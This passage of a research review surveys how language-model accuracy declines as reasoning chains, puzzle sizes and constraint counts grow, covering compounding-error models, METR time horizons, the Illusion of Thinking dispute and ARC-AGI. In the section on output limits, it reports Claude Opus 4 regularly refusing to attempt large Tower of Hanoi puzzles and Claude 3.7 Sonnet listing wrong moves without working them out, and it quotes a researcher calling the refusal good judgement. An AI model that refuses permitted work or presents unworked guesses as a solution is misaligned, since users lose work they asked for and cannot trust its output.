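Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue for the quadratic term in *The Deterministic Horizon*. In their main test, a model must rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours, writing out the list after each swap. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps needed to solve it. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of puzzles at depths up to 10, 43% at depths of 21 to 30, and 6.6% at depths beyond 50. Across twelve models from 2024 and 2025, accuracy fell to 50% at depths ranging from 19 (Qwen-2.5-7B) to 31 (o3-mini).

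For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step. At depth 30, the summed error rate is 30 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 30² / 2 = 1.05. The predicted success rate is therefore e^−1.05, or 35%, and GPT-4o scored 34%.

Accuracy falls slightly faster with depth than a constant error rate per step would predict. A constant rate with the same 50% horizon would leave about 24% success at depths in the mid-forties, but GPT-4o scored 14% between 41 and 50. With 5,000 puzzles, that gap is large enough to reject a constant rate. An appendix describes the decay as "only mildly super-exponential", and at the horizon itself the quadratic term accounts for only about a third of the exponent. In the written solutions that Guo and colleagues analysed, models made an error 3.1% of the time after a correct step. A constant 3.1% error rate would by itself give a horizon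 of 22 steps, the same as GPT-4o's.

Longer puzzles also used longer lists, so the bend in the curve may partly reflect list size. Guo and colleagues point to two other tasks, simulating simple machines and logic circuits, in which size and depth varied separately. GPT-4o's horizons on these tasks were 21 and 23. These results are good evidence that growing lists don't set the horizon, but the horizon is only the point where accuracy falls to 50%, so it doesn't show whether the curve bends. The 8,192-token limit on each visible answer may also have cut off some of the longest attempts.

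Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. For each new token, an attention head assigns a weight to every earlier position and takes in a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. Guo and colleagues assume that the stored vectors are nearly uncorrelated and that a head of dimension d can tell apart only about √d directions among them. They then derive a limit on how much information one layer can read, which grows as

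H × log₂ L × √d

for H heads and a context of L tokens. (They also assume that nearly all of a head's weight falls on about √L positions, but this limit doesn't depend on it.) With figures borrowed from GPT-3's published design, it comes to about 18,400 bits. The order of 16 items takes 44 bits. The limit is some 400 times too generous to explain the failures, as the paper acknowledges.

Guo and colleagues suggest that individual steps become less reliable as the text grows, because attention spreads over more of it and may pick up the current state less clearly. In five open-weight models, accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But spread and errors both grow with depth, so they could correlate even if one didn't cause the other. Guo and colleagues estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the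 error rate. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to key tokens, which they didn't measure. They also cut Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 and found almost the same horizon. This is weak evidence against a memory limit, because the model's answers averaged about 1,400 tokens and fitted into the smaller window anyway. The attention explanation remains a conjecture, though the horizons themselves are solid measurements for these models on these tasks.

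Giving the models a search program improved accuracy far more than any change of prompt. At depths above 20, the twelve models solved between 17% and 42% of the puzzles unaided and between 76% and 94% with the program. The program finds the whole solution, so the model only has to enter the problem correctly and copy out the result. These steps still got harder with depth, and GPT-4o's accuracy with the program fell from 94% on the shallowest puzzles to 82% on the deepest. Because the program never makes a mistake, the gap between aided and unaided accuracy is an upper estimate of how much delegation can improve accuracy.

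A horizon of 19 to 31 steps isn't a general limit on chaining, either, as GPT-5's far longer running totals show.

### A double-exponential drop

*How Focused Are LLMs?* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the steepest curve, from tests in which models repeat one operation along a string. In the simplest task, the model replaces each letter with the next one in a small alphabet, so with the letters A to D, "ADBAA" becomes "BACBB". The other two tasks are adding two long numbers and multiplying strings of Pauli operators while keeping track of an overall factor. Pauli operators are symbols from quantum mechanics with a fixed multiplication table, in which X times Y is iZ, for example. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, with tools switched off. An answer counted only if the entire string was right.

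Accuracy stayed near perfect on short strings and then dropped rapidly, typically between 10 and 100 symbols. The double-exponential formula fits this pattern. With β = 0.0001 and α = 1.1, for example, success is 99% at 20 symbols, 85% at 40, 19% at 60 and under 1% at 70. This is a cliff in the strict sense, because compounding the accuracy at 20 symbols would predict 96% at 70.

Hou and colleagues define a characteristic length for the drop,

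N* ≈ 1 + ln(1/β) / ln α,

which is where the error rate per symbol reaches 1. In the example it is 98, although success has already halved by 52. For comparing models, they use the length at which success is 50%.

To explain the drop, they treat each symbol as a tiny magnet that points up if the symbol is correct (sᵢ = +1) and down if it is wrong (sᵢ = −1). The energy of a whole answer is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − h Σ sᵢ,

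and answers with lower energy are more likely. The term with h is the pull of the prompt towards correct symbols. The couplings Jᵢⱼ are random numbers standing for interference between symbols i and j, which Hou and colleagues trace to attention linking every token to the earlier ones. The prompt's pull grows in proportion to the number of symbols, but the number of pairs grows with its square, so interference wins once the string is long enough. With no interference, α is 1 and the exponential curve returns.

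The fitted model reproduces the observed shape, which supports it, but it does not measure attention. Other mechanisms would also produce a sharp drop. An AI model could lose its place in a long row of similar letters, or it could work through short strings letter by letter and take shortcuts on long ones, as models apparently did with long strings in the grammar test of Petty and colleagues.

In the letter task, no letter depends on the result for another, so the chain depth is 1 however long the string is. The sharp drop in accuracy as the output gets longer therefore isn't evidence of a limit on how many rules a model can chain. Addition and the Pauli task do have some dependence between steps, because of carrying in addition and the overall factor in the Pauli task.

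One way to test the formula is to split a 60-symbol string into three separate prompts of 20 symbols each. If accuracy per symbol were a constant p, splitting would not change the success rate, because (p²⁰)³ = p⁶⁰. Under the double-exponential curve above, success would rise from 19% to 96%, minus any errors from cutting and rejoining the string.

### What exact match does to a curve

Schaeffer and colleagues compare two formulas to argue that exact match can make gradual change look sudden. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L, while its expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a 100-token answer, as p improves from 0.95 to 0.99 and then 0.999, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 5 to 1 to 0.1, while the exact-match score rises from 0.6% to 37% to 90%. If p stays fixed and the answer gets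 longer, the exact-match score falls towards zero even though the share of correct tokens stays the same.

However, exact match with a constant p produces an exponential curve, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so it can't explain the downward bend that Hou and colleagues found. Counting correct symbols would help to show what caused the bend. If 99% of the symbols were still right on strings of 100, an exact-match score near zero would mean that the errors were spread unusually evenly, with at least one in almost every string. If the share of correct symbols was lower on long strings, p was not constant. The count should allow for skipped letters, because a single skip shifts all the later letters and would otherwise make them look wrong too.

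A plain exponential decline in accuracy looks S-shaped when length is plotted on a logarithmic scale, with a flat top followed by a steep fall. Charts of AI agents' performance on long tasks usually use this scale.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran AI agents on software and research tasks and compared their success with the time people need for the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it summarised each agent by its 50% horizon, the task length in human working time at which the agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that success falls on longer tasks because an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If so, the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element, and doubling the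 length of a task squares the chance of success.

Ord found that an exponential curve, which has one free parameter, fits the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. If the failure rate is constant, as the exponential assumes, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Across models, METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts about three times.

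People did better on long tasks than they would have with a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, success at twelve hours would be 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord points out that averaging over people of different ability would have a similar effect.

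In February 2026, Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis that had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model. Most agents had a k of about 0.6, and humans had 0.37. Taken at face value, a k below 1 means that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. METR's ratios of four to six also imply a k below 1, between about 0.63 and 0.82.

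In November 2026, Zhao showed that the curve can't support this reading, for a reason Ord had given in a 2025 footnote. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hard ones drop out of the successes early, so the average failure rate falls even though the rate within every task is constant. Zhao proved that success curves of the kind METR fits can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely they are measured.

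Comparing repeated runs of the same task can show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If it has an independent 50% chance on every run of every task, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed 50% of the time.

Zhao uses this to measure k. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long, because e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−λ·2t). The longer task must be more than twice as long to be equally hard if the rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if the rate rises. In general, it must be 2^(1/k) times as long, provided that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length.

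Zhao applied the method to METR's repeated runs and found no significant sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the method pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising rate when he used all tasks, but none did when he used only tasks where METR had timed people rather than estimated how long they would take. Even a clear rise could mean either that an agent becomes more error-prone as it works or that longer tasks are harder for AI than one would expect from the extra time people need. Telling these apart would require testing the same task cut off at several lengths.

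A constant half-life remains a usable rule of thumb around the 50% mark, and the evidence for replacing it has turned out to be inconclusive. Predictions for very reliable performance depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data don't favour either curve.

### When errors are not independent

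A model that notices its mistakes can succeed more often than its raw error rate predicts. With errors in 2% of steps, 50 steps in a row succeed 36% of the time. If the model immediately catches and repairs half the errors, the effective error rate is 1% and success rises to 61%, though the curve is still exponential. If repairs come many steps later, short chains end before they can happen. An estimate of per-step accuracy p from short chains then doesn't reflect those repairs, and long chains succeed more often than pⁿ predicts.

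Ordinary models that answer in one go show little sign of correcting their mistakes later in the output. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, and average accuracy differed by about 43% between the shortest and the longest. Models rarely gave a wrong answer and then a right one in the same output, and counting those later answers raised accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

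Errors can also share a cause. Suppose a model misreads one of the rules in 10% of its attempts and then gets every step wrong. In its other attempts, it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Its accuracy on single steps is 90%, and compounding that figure over 50 steps gives a success rate below 1%. Its actual success rate would be 86%, because nearly all the errors fall in the same 10% of attempts.

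Linked errors therefore don't by themselves make accuracy fall faster than pⁿ, although Chapra and colleagues expect them to. If p is the average accuracy over all steps, they make it fall more slowly. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, 81% of attempts have no errors. If both steps always fail together, 90% have none. Guo and colleagues found that errors were almost three times as likely after another error, but they correctly note that this doesn't justify lowering the predicted chance of a flawless chain. Shared causes of error reduce accuracy below pⁿ only when they get stronger with length, as the effects of a longer list or a more crowded context might.

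The same issue affects attempts to measure p step by step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) scored each decision in long agent runs, found that accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last, and concluded that the error rate rises during a run. But the first error typically came about a third of the way through, and the agents seldom recovered, so most later decisions were made in runs that had already gone wrong. Earlier mistakes could therefore explain some or all of the decline. Testing whether p itself falls requires counting only the steps with no earlier errors in the run.

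## Puzzles of growing size and the dispute over their collapse

The best-known report of a sudden collapse in accuracy came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four kinds of puzzle, adding one piece at a time until every model scored close to zero. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, concluded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that even the newest reasoning models couldn't reason reliably beyond their training data. Within days, other researchers objected that some of the puzzles were impossible and that others required unreasonably long answers. Shojaee and colleagues then revised the paper, answered the objections in an appendix and dropped the most disputed tests.

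### Four puzzles and three ranges of size

In each puzzle the model has to write out a complete list of moves.

- In Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs. The solver moves them all to the third peg, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row on either side of an empty space and must swap sides. They can only go forward, by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
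- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. No single formula gives the number of crossings, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) points out, because it also depends on how many people the boat holds.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

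Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's output. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program replayed every answer and counted it as correct if all its moves were legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

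On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest ones, both kinds failed. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, at four checkers of each colour (24 moves) in the checker puzzle and, in most cases, at three pairs (11 crossings) in River Crossing.

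The finding that drew the most attention was that the reasoning models began to write less before answering as the puzzles neared the point of collapse, although most were far below their token limits. Until then, they had written more as the puzzles grew. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smallest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the decline as a sign of a basic limit on how far reasoning can scale.

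They also put a solution procedure in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and accuracy hardly changed. For Tower of Hanoi, this is fair evidence that the models had trouble carrying out a procedure as well as finding one. For Checker Jumping, the evidence is much weaker, because a model that follows the procedure still has to search for the solution. The procedure is a backtracking search, which tries each possible move and goes back if it leads to a dead end.

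### Moves, search and depth

Shojaee and colleagues call the number of moves a puzzle's "compositional depth". In Tower of Hanoi, though, the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard each move is to find, because a solver who knows the pattern never has to search. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered move, going one peg further round in the same direction each time, and the correct even-numbered move is always the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place.

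The required chain of reasoning is also shorter than the number of moves. A solver who tracks the disks goes through 1,023 dependent steps to move ten of them, but each move can also be calculated directly from its step number. The number of zeros at the end of the step number in binary, plus one, gives the disk that moves. Step 12 is 1100 in binary, so disk 3 moves. Similar formulas give the pegs, so a solver could in principle work out move 1,000 without knowing the first 999.

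River Crossing has a short solution, but finding it requires search. Many choices of who crosses next immediately break the safety rule or leave no good way to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. It typically broke a rule by the fourth crossing.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that there are still far fewer possible 11-move crossings than possible 255-move sequences for Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. They suggest that models have seen few River Crossing puzzles in training, which is plausible, though they didn't test it. The comparison of search spaces is less convincing, because a solver who knows the rule for Tower of Hanoi doesn't search.

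One of the published reasoning traces points to a simpler problem. In a puzzle with only two actor-agent pairs, Claude objected to a legal position because an actor was near another agent, although the actor's own agent was present. It then accepted a solution that breaks the rule at the third crossing. The model misapplied a single rule in a puzzle that takes five crossings, so the error had little to do with the length of the chain.

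Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the size of the boat. Gemini solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with four and five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because, with four seats, each actor can stay with their own agent: two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and repeating this moves everyone in 197 crossings with no hard decisions. The 100-pair result shows that the model can follow a repetitive plan for much longer than the collapse at 11 crossings would suggest, but it is not evidence of deep search. Difficulty again depended on how much search a puzzle required rather than on the length of its solution, as it did in the branching graphs of Rameshkumar and colleagues.

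### How steep the fall is

Charts of Tower of Hanoi results usually plot accuracy against the number of disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the chart in effect shows moves on a logarithmic scale, where even a constant error rate per move looks like a steep fall in accuracy. A model that gets 99.7% of its moves right will solve 91% of puzzles with five disks, 68% with seven, 22% with nine and 5% with ten.

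Some of the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues report is no steeper than compounding errors would produce. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine. If errors compound with each move, about 3% of attempts should succeed with nine disks, and at that rate there is a more than 40% chance that all 25 attempts would fail.

*Lost in Context* (2026) gives accuracies for five reasoning models at nine puzzle sizes. The table shows two of the models, with the accuracy that compounding would predict from the six-disk score.

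| Disks | Moves | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (predicted) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (predicted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 63 | 92% | 96% |
| 7 | 127 | 74% (85%) | 82% (92%) |
| 8 | 255 | 41% (71%) | 55% (85%) |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8% (26%) | 16% (52%) |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% (0.4%) | 2% (7%) |

Both models do worse than compounding predicts. For the older model, the implied error rate per move rises from 0.13% at six disks to 0.35% at eight, then falls to 0.25% at ten. This is a cliff in the strict sense, but a fairly gentle one. It may also be partly due to the number of disks, since the model has more to keep track of in each move with ten disks than with six.

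Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, removed that confound. They always used ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, so that only the number of moves varied. They shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions and gave the models the binary rule for which disk to move. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

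Their explanation is that small errors in attention add up as the text gets longer, and that a model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. They assume that the typical size of the largest error grows in proportion to c, and that errors can point in q different directions. Accuracy is then the probability that the error stays below the threshold. For q = 2, their general formula reduces to

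a(c) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r is a noise rate. If r is such that accuracy is 50% at 100 moves, the formula gives 94% at 50 moves, 16% at 200 and 4% at 400. Compounding the accuracy at 50 moves would predict 88% at 100. The formula therefore produces a cliff, followed by a long tail in which accuracy falls more slowly than an exponential would. (The implied error rates of Claude Sonnet 3.7 also rise and then fall.)

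Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the models fail because noise accumulates, not because their reasoning fails. The prompt supplied the procedure and the curve fitted well, so a lack of problem-solving ability probably didn't cause the failures. The evidence for accumulated noise is weaker, because they didn't measure the errors in attention and a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many smooth declines. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until they made the model follow one fixed method.

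Shojaee and colleagues had considered a related objection, that random sampling of tokens causes an error somewhere in any long answer. They reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its top-scoring token, and its accuracy still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but errors could still compound because the top-scoring token can be wrong too. Tower of Hanoi also has only one starting position for each number of disks, so repeated runs at temperature zero add little to a single attempt.

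### Output limits and early stopping

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Claude Opus wrote most of the text. Its central objection was that the models had run out of room to answer, and the first version got the arithmetic wrong. It assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step. At ten tokens a move, a solution of M moves would then take

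10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) ≈ 5M² tokens,

which exceeds 64,000 at seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles and go straight to the final list. That version also gave five tokens a move in the text while its formula used ten.

Lawsen corrected both errors. The final list grows in proportion to M, so eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and 12 disks need about 41,000, which is still within the limit. The original objection therefore no longer applies at eight disks. Lawsen later said the paper had been a joke, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

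Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually comes around the 40th or 50th of 255 moves with eight disks, and around the 100th of 1,023 with ten. They removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks because the solutions could not fit in the models' output. They find it odd that models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but passed move 100 with ten. If the error rate per move were constant, the first error would tend to come at about the same move in puzzles of any size. A constant rate could therefore explain early errors in long solutions, but errors that come earlier in the longer solution suggest that the models approached the largest puzzles differently.

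Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, reproduced part of the experiment and read the answers. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try. Chan considers this good judgement. Whether or not it was, this behaviour explains the fall in effort on large puzzles much better than an inability to think for longer. It doesn't explain the errors at seven and eight disks, where accuracy was already falling and Chan reports no such behaviour.

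Two experiments tried to remove the need for a long answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few moves per prompt, starting each time from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress. In the other experiment, Su, Marques and colleagues (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, 2025) let a model make one move at a time through a tool that showed it the resulting position. This didn't delay the collapse either.

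These results are strong evidence that output length isn't the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence against compounding errors, since a model that produces ten moves at a time still has to get all 255 right. Splitting up the task may also make each move harder to choose, because a model that sees only the current position has to work out each time how far through the solution it is. But a 2025 system that had models vote on every move completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error.

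### Crossings that cannot be made

In the original version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. These puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Such a boat can get at most five pairs across safely, whereas a boat that holds four can get any number across.

The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds because most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. They are right about the models they tested, and the error doesn't affect the other three puzzles. But without the impossible sizes, the remaining result is a failure on a small puzzle, which can't show much about how accuracy changes with length. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with two-person boats in the replication by Dellibarda Varela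 and colleagues, so even in 2025, not all reasoning models failed at three pairs.

Lawsen raises a smaller problem with Blocks World. The prompt, as Lawsen quotes it, calls for the shortest solution, which is far harder to find than just any solution, although the scoring accepted longer ones too. The prompt in the revised paper calls only for a sequence of moves.

### Listing moves or writing a program

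Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that writing a program proves little, because the standard solution to Tower of Hanoi is widely available online and models have probably memorised it. They compare this to a student using software in an exam on integration. Chan answers that people would also write a program, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. Chan also asks why anyone should test the model alone when chatbots come with a code interpreter.

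The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A correct program is good evidence that a model knows the procedure, and a user who wants the puzzle solved should ask for one. But the program is a few lines long, and the computer that runs it does all the chaining. It tells us nothing about how many rules the model itself can apply in sequence without a slip, and for that question the list of moves is the better test. (A similar dispute surrounds ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive grid games on which scores depend heavily on the harness.)

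### Results from newer models

Later models do better on these puzzles, but their accuracy still falls as the puzzles grow. In *Lost in Context*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16% of the ten-disk puzzles, compared with 8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 34% with eight disks and 7% with ten.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) disputes the idea that language models can't get past six disks. GPT-5-mini solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing length on its own and 91% when it worked through a planning system, but an average over many lengths doesn't show where accuracy begins to drop. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the puzzle into levels. Every model solved the first two, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided total failure at the fourth.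 On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro managed the fourth level, and no model managed the fifth.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested more recent models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on a different task with a long sequence of dependent steps. Without tools, each got 3 of 100 problems right at a depth of 127. At 255, Sol got one right and Opus none. With tools, accuracy was 88%. The paper calls this a collapse, but a model that gets a little over 97% of its steps right would also score 3% at 127 steps and almost nothing at 255. Most of the tests were at these large depths, so they don't show whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually at smaller depths.

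### Effort when tasks share a prompt

Newer results show that models don't always write less on the problems they fail, so writing less can't explain every collapse. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used about 102,000 tokens on its failed attempts at the easiest mathematical problems and 74,000 at the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also used fewer tokens on the hardest problems, but Kimi K2.6 used slightly more, counting all its attempts. In the puzzles of *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), all the models wrote several times as much on hard problems as on easy ones but still failed, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 83.8% to 5.7%.

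In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, published in October, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) studied effort without chaining by putting several unrelated problems from the same test into one prompt. For each model, they used only problems it had solved three times out of three when given alone. A problem with a 90% success rate still passes that filter 73% of the time, so they measured single-problem accuracy again in fresh runs and used that as the baseline.

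They then scored every problem separately, so a drop in accuracy per problem as more problems shared a prompt would show that the problems affected each other. Accuracy per problem fell for every model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points when ten problems shared a prompt. The same happened on all the other tests except two sets of questions that need little reasoning. Nearly all the answers fitted comfortably within the context window.

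To measure effort, Li and colleagues labelled the problems and counted the reasoning tokens that a model spent on each. With k problems in the prompt, the tokens per problem shrank to roughly

T(k) / T(1) ≈ kᵐ,

where the median value of m across models and tests was −0.54. For ten problems that is 10^(−0.54) = 0.29, so each one got about 29% of its usual reasoning. The exponent varied a lot, from −0.04 to −0.88. Claude Opus 5 cut back much less than the median: with six GPQA-Diamond problems in a prompt, its output per problem fell by only 18%, where an exponent of −0.54 implies a cut of 62%.

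Models shortened their reasoning by about the same share on long and short problems, but accuracy fell more on the long ones. Suppose a model normally spends 2,000 tokens on a problem that needs 400, and 6,000 on a problem that needs 4,000. If it uses only 29% of its usual reasoning, it spends 580 tokens on the first problem, which is still enough, and 1,740 on the second, which is not. A given model tended to fail on the same problems whatever the size of the batch, while different models mostly failed on different problems. Li and colleagues also forced models to stop reasoning early with one problem per prompt, and accuracy again fell most on the problems with long reasoning. The shorter reasoning therefore probably causes the errors.

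Models sometimes put too little reasoning into problems they can solve, even when nobody has set a limit. This may also explain failures on long chains, if each step gets less reasoning as the chain grows. Per-step accuracy would then fall with length, as it must for overall accuracy to collapse suddenly.

Li and colleagues offer their account for independent tasks only, and there are good reasons not to extend it to chains. If each of k steps gets k^(−0.54) of its usual tokens, the total is proportional to k × k^(−0.54) = k^(0.46), which still rises with k, as it does for every exponent they found. But in the puzzles of Shojaee and colleagues, total reasoning fell near the collapse, so something else must have happened there, such as the giving up that Chan observed. A single step in a chain is also usually simple, and accuracy held up on simple problems when they shared a prompt. And errors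 carry forward in a chain, which they can't do in a batch of unrelated problems. To extend the account to chains, one would have to show that reasoning per step shrinks as the chain gets longer, and that restoring it brings accuracy back.

### Many constraints on one answer

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) varied another kind of load that involves no chaining. The study gave 15 models one to 12 constraints on a single piece of writing, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs, and used a program to check each constraint. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer constraints.

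With k constraints, the average pass rate per constraint was about 72% × 0.922^(k−1), so each extra constraint made all the others slightly harder to meet. At eight constraints the average was 41%, and 5.7% of answers met all eight. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent within a model, but raising 41% to the eighth power would give under 0.1%. The actual rate was higher because models differed widely, and the strong ones produced most of the answers that met every constraint.

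Vasileva calls the decline a phase transition, but the fitted curve for meeting all the constraints is close to exponential, with each extra constraint multiplying the success rate by about 0.69. Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and correcting their answers or taking the best of five attempts let them handle only one or two more constraints.

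## Evidence from the ARC-AGI grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Unlike the prompts for Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, ARC tasks don't state the rules. A task typically shows three to five pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is right.

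Here is a small invented task in which two rules interact. The digits stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell.

| Grid | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First input | 0 3 0 | 3 0 0 | 0 0 3 |
| First output | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 8 8 8 |
| Second input | 0 3 0 | 3 3 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Second output | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 3 3 0 |
| Test input | 3 0 0 | 3 0 3 | 0 3 0 |

Every coloured cell falls to the bottom of its column, and then any row without gaps changes to colour 8. The correct answer has an empty top row, 3 0 0 in the middle and 8 8 8 at the bottom. The test input has no full row until the cells have fallen, so a solver that looked for full rows first would leave the bottom row as 3 3 3.

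A solver may get an ARC puzzle wrong because it missed the second rule or because it stopped a falling cell one row too early, so ARC scores don't distinguish failures to discover rules from failures to chain them.

### How the second version differs from the first

*ARC-AGI-2*, a paper on the second version of the puzzles, reports that the best scores on the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed around 34% between 2020 and early 2024, even though language models grew more than 10,000-fold. The best entry in a 2024 contest then reached 55.5%, and in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% by making 1,024 attempts at each task, at about $4,500 per task.

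Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps, and a program that tries enough candidate rules can solve many of them. The designers of ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, kept the format but changed the tasks in four ways, which Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, describe:

- More tasks have several steps, each of which works on the result of the one before.
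- Some shapes or colours act as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out.
- Some rules apply differently depending on context. In the example above, cells might fall down if a marker is red and up if it is blue.
- There are more candidate rules to search through, including plausible ones that give slightly wrong answers.

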